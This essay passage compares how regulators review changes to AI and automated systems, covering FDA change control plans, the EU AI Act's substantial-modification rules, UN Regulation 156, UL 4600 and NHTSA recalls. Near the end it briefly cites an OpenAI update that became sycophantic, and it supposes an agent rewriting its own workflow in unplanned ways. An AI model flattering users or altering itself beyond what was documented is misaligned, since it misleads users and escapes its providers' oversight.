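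A plan is in effect an acceptance gate that a regulator has approved in advance, and it has the same weaknesses as other gates. In the example, a version that really finds only 94% of bleeds has about a 34% chance of passing on 200 scans. If the manufacturer can retrain and retry after a failure, and the next two versions are no better, the chance that at least one of the three passes is about 71%. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or demands stronger evidence after each one. The fixed 95% threshold has an advantage over comparing each version with the last, because it doesn't fall as small losses accumulate.

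The FDA's guidance allows predetermined change control plans to cover both changes that software makes automatically and those that people install. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA is thus more open than the aviation regulators to a system that changes in service, provided the manufacturer can describe the changes beforehand.

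A change plan offers much less protection against external threats. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the software's accuracy falls, the software is still the version the FDA authorised, so there is no change to trigger a review. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a missed bleed may look like an ordinary diagnostic error and go unreported.

### The EU AI Act

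The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose between job applicants. Article 15 covers both kinds of threat in a single requirement that these systems be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". The Act mentions redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It sets no numerical limit, so providers will depend on technical standards to judge how much resilience is enough.

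Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose that half the applicants in each of two groups would do a job well. Hiring software estimates 50% for group A and 40% for group B, and recommends only people from groups above 45%. The employer hires nobody from group B, so more data from that employer will not correct the estimate. The developer has to break this feedback loop, for example by recommending some applicants from group B anyway or by getting outcome data from elsewhere.

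The loop is an example of performative prediction. The wording of this duty seems too narrow. A company that collects the same data and retrains its software by hand each month has the same loop, but its software may not count as a system that "continues to learn". The general duty of resilience and the Act's separate rules on training data may cover that case, but less directly.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change is substantial if

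it was not planned in the initial assessment, **and** it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose

For the hiring software, this gives:

| Change | Planned? | Compliance or purpose affected? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correction to the colour of a button | No | No | No |
| Monthly retraining within limits that the provider documented | Yes | Possibly | No |
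| A different model with much lower accuracy for older applicants | No | Compliance | Yes |
| Use of the software to choose whom to dismiss | No | Purpose | Yes |

Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. This resembles the FDA's plans, but an outside regulator need not have approved the range of changes. The provider carries out the assessment itself for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, while some other systems need an independent body to assess them.

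The definition doesn't require a person to make the change. If an agent rewrites its workflow in an unplanned way and becomes less accurate or less secure as a result, the system may need a new assessment before its provider knows about the change. A provider could try to avoid this by planning for "any change to the agent's memory", but the documentation must also describe the planned changes in performance and how the system will be kept compliant, which is hard to do for notes the agent hasn't written yet.

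Article 43 does not apply if only the environment changes. The provider must instead collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and correct the system if it no longer complies.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly.

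This timetable largely doesn't apply to aircraft and cars, because the Act regulates them through the law for each sector. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation, and EASA bases its proposed rules on that article.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, the automotive standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction, deals mainly with external threats. Its clause on observation after release calls for engineers to evaluate the risk of any newly discovered hazardous scenario and, if necessary, change the car.

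UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, connects this monitoring to the assurance case. It requires developers to define safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case is still true. The braking car needs friction of at least 0.51, so its developer could count how often braking shows less friction than that. If this happens more often than the case assumes, the argument is wrong, even if no car has hit anything. UL 4600 also requires developers to work out how each change to the vehicle affects the case and to have an independent assessor review it. The standard has legal force only where a regulator or a contract adopts it.

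UN Regulation 156 is binding in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU, and it deals with internal threats. It works in steps:

1. The manufacturer sets up a system for managing software updates, and an approval authority audits and certifies it for up to three years.
2. Before each update, the manufacturer works out whether it will affect any characteristic that an authority has approved, such as the brakes.
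3. If it will, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or obtain a new one. If not, the manufacturer records its reasons and can release the update.
4. If an update sent over the air fails during installation, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

The authority mostly checks the manufacturer's process and relies on the manufacturer to classify each update correctly. If an update slightly lengthened the braking car's reaction time, a manufacturer that retested the car only on dry asphalt could follow its own procedure and still miss the danger on poorer surfaces. The regulation also defines an update as a package that upgrades the software, which fits self-modification poorly when a vision network adapts itself to fog without producing a package.

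Newer UN work addresses the two kinds of threat together. In January 2026, a UN working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft global regulation for automated driving and sent it to the UN's main forum on vehicle rules for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, and to monitor their vehicles and report on them after release.

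The United States does not apply Regulation 156. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and an ordinary software update needs no federal approval. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles and updates are released. Its order, revised in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and then provide a remedy. In 2025 NHTSA also announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those on windscreen wipers.

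NHTSA can treat a car's response to floods or road works as a defect that warrants a recall even if the car's software has not changed since release, as the Waymo recalls show. The US system therefore treats external and internal threats more evenly than Regulation 156 does, but it generally acts only after an incident. States can go further and restrict where driverless cars operate, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

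### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers review | Who reviews | What evidence is renewed | If only the environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, for learned AI | Any new version | The developer and the FAA | The safety assurance of that version | In-service monitoring |
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the plan | The FDA | A new application with test results | Reports of injuries and malfunctions |
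| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A substantial modification | The provider or, for some systems, an independent body | The conformity assessment | Monitoring after sale |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved characteristic | An approval authority, once the manufacturer has identified the effect | The tests behind that approval | Not covered |
| US federal vehicle rules | A safety defect | The manufacturer and NHTSA | The recall report and the case for the remedy | A recall, if the car's response is a defect |
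| ISO 21448 | A design change or a newly found hazard | The developer | The evaluation of remaining risk | A new hazard triggers the same review |
| UL 4600 | A design change or an indicator that contradicts the case | The developer and an independent assessor | The affected parts of the assurance case | An indicator triggers the same review |

The two voluntary standards in the last rows of the table most directly link a false assumption about the environment to the argument that relied on it. The binding rules also require companies to act on some of the problems they find, but none requires them to list assumptions to check against real conditions.

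The FAA roadmap is a policy statement, so its row describes the FAA's intentions. EASA has no row because its rules are still proposals.

### Does change control delay safety fixes?

Developers can fairly complain that a review meant to block bad updates also delays good ones. The FAA acknowledges part of this, noting that having to assure each update limits how often a developer can release one. The faulty version stays in use while its correction awaits approval.

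Whether the delay is worth it depends on four quantities. Let h be the harm that the existing fault does each day and T the length of the review in days. Let p be the chance that the fix is itself harmful, and d the chance that the review would detect this. If a harmful fix would do total harm H before somebody withdrew it, the review prevents more harm than it causes when

p·d·H > h·T

Suppose a fault injures one person every 20 days, so h is 0.05, and a review takes 30 days. On average, 1.5 people are injured during the delay. If 5% of fixes are harmful, the review detects half of those, and each would injure ten people, the review prevents only 0.25 injuries on average. The review would have to take less than five days to prevent more injuries than the delay allows. Releasing the fix in stages further weakens the case for a long review because it reduces H.

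The best reply is that a company can often switch off the faulty function, restrict the operational design domain or restore an earlier version that has already passed review. Any of these can bring h close to zero, so waiting for the review adds almost no risk. Tesla used such stopgaps in 2021 before its correction was ready. This reply fails when the function protects people and has no substitute. Switching off an insulin pump, for example, may be worse than leaving a rare fault in it.

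The first fix for a fault is often inadequate. Waymo's early restrictions on freeway driving did not stop its cars from entering more closed lanes, so a fix released quickly can leave people at risk while the company believes it has solved the problem. This supports testing the fix under the conditions that revealed the fault, but it doesn't show that a regulator has to do the testing.

Advance plans address part of the complaint. They work best for changes that a manufacturer can predict, but the most urgent fixes are often for conditions that nobody foresaw. A plan can narrow this gap if it covers a method for fixing faults rather than a list of specific faults. It might allow retraining on any new failure as long as the intended use and the tests stay the same. A fix that needs a new sensor or a new kind of fallback would still require a fresh review.

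Slow reviews may also lead developers to release fewer and larger updates, an effect the formula leaves out. Large updates are harder to assess because changes that each look harmless can fail together, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic update. The AI Act exempts old systems until their design changes, which gives developers another reason not to change them. A short review for narrow corrections and a longer one for broad changes would reduce both problems. The FAA similarly calls for methods of assuring a revision that are "sufficient and proportional". Someone would still have to decide which changes are narrow, which is hard to know for a retrained network before testing it.
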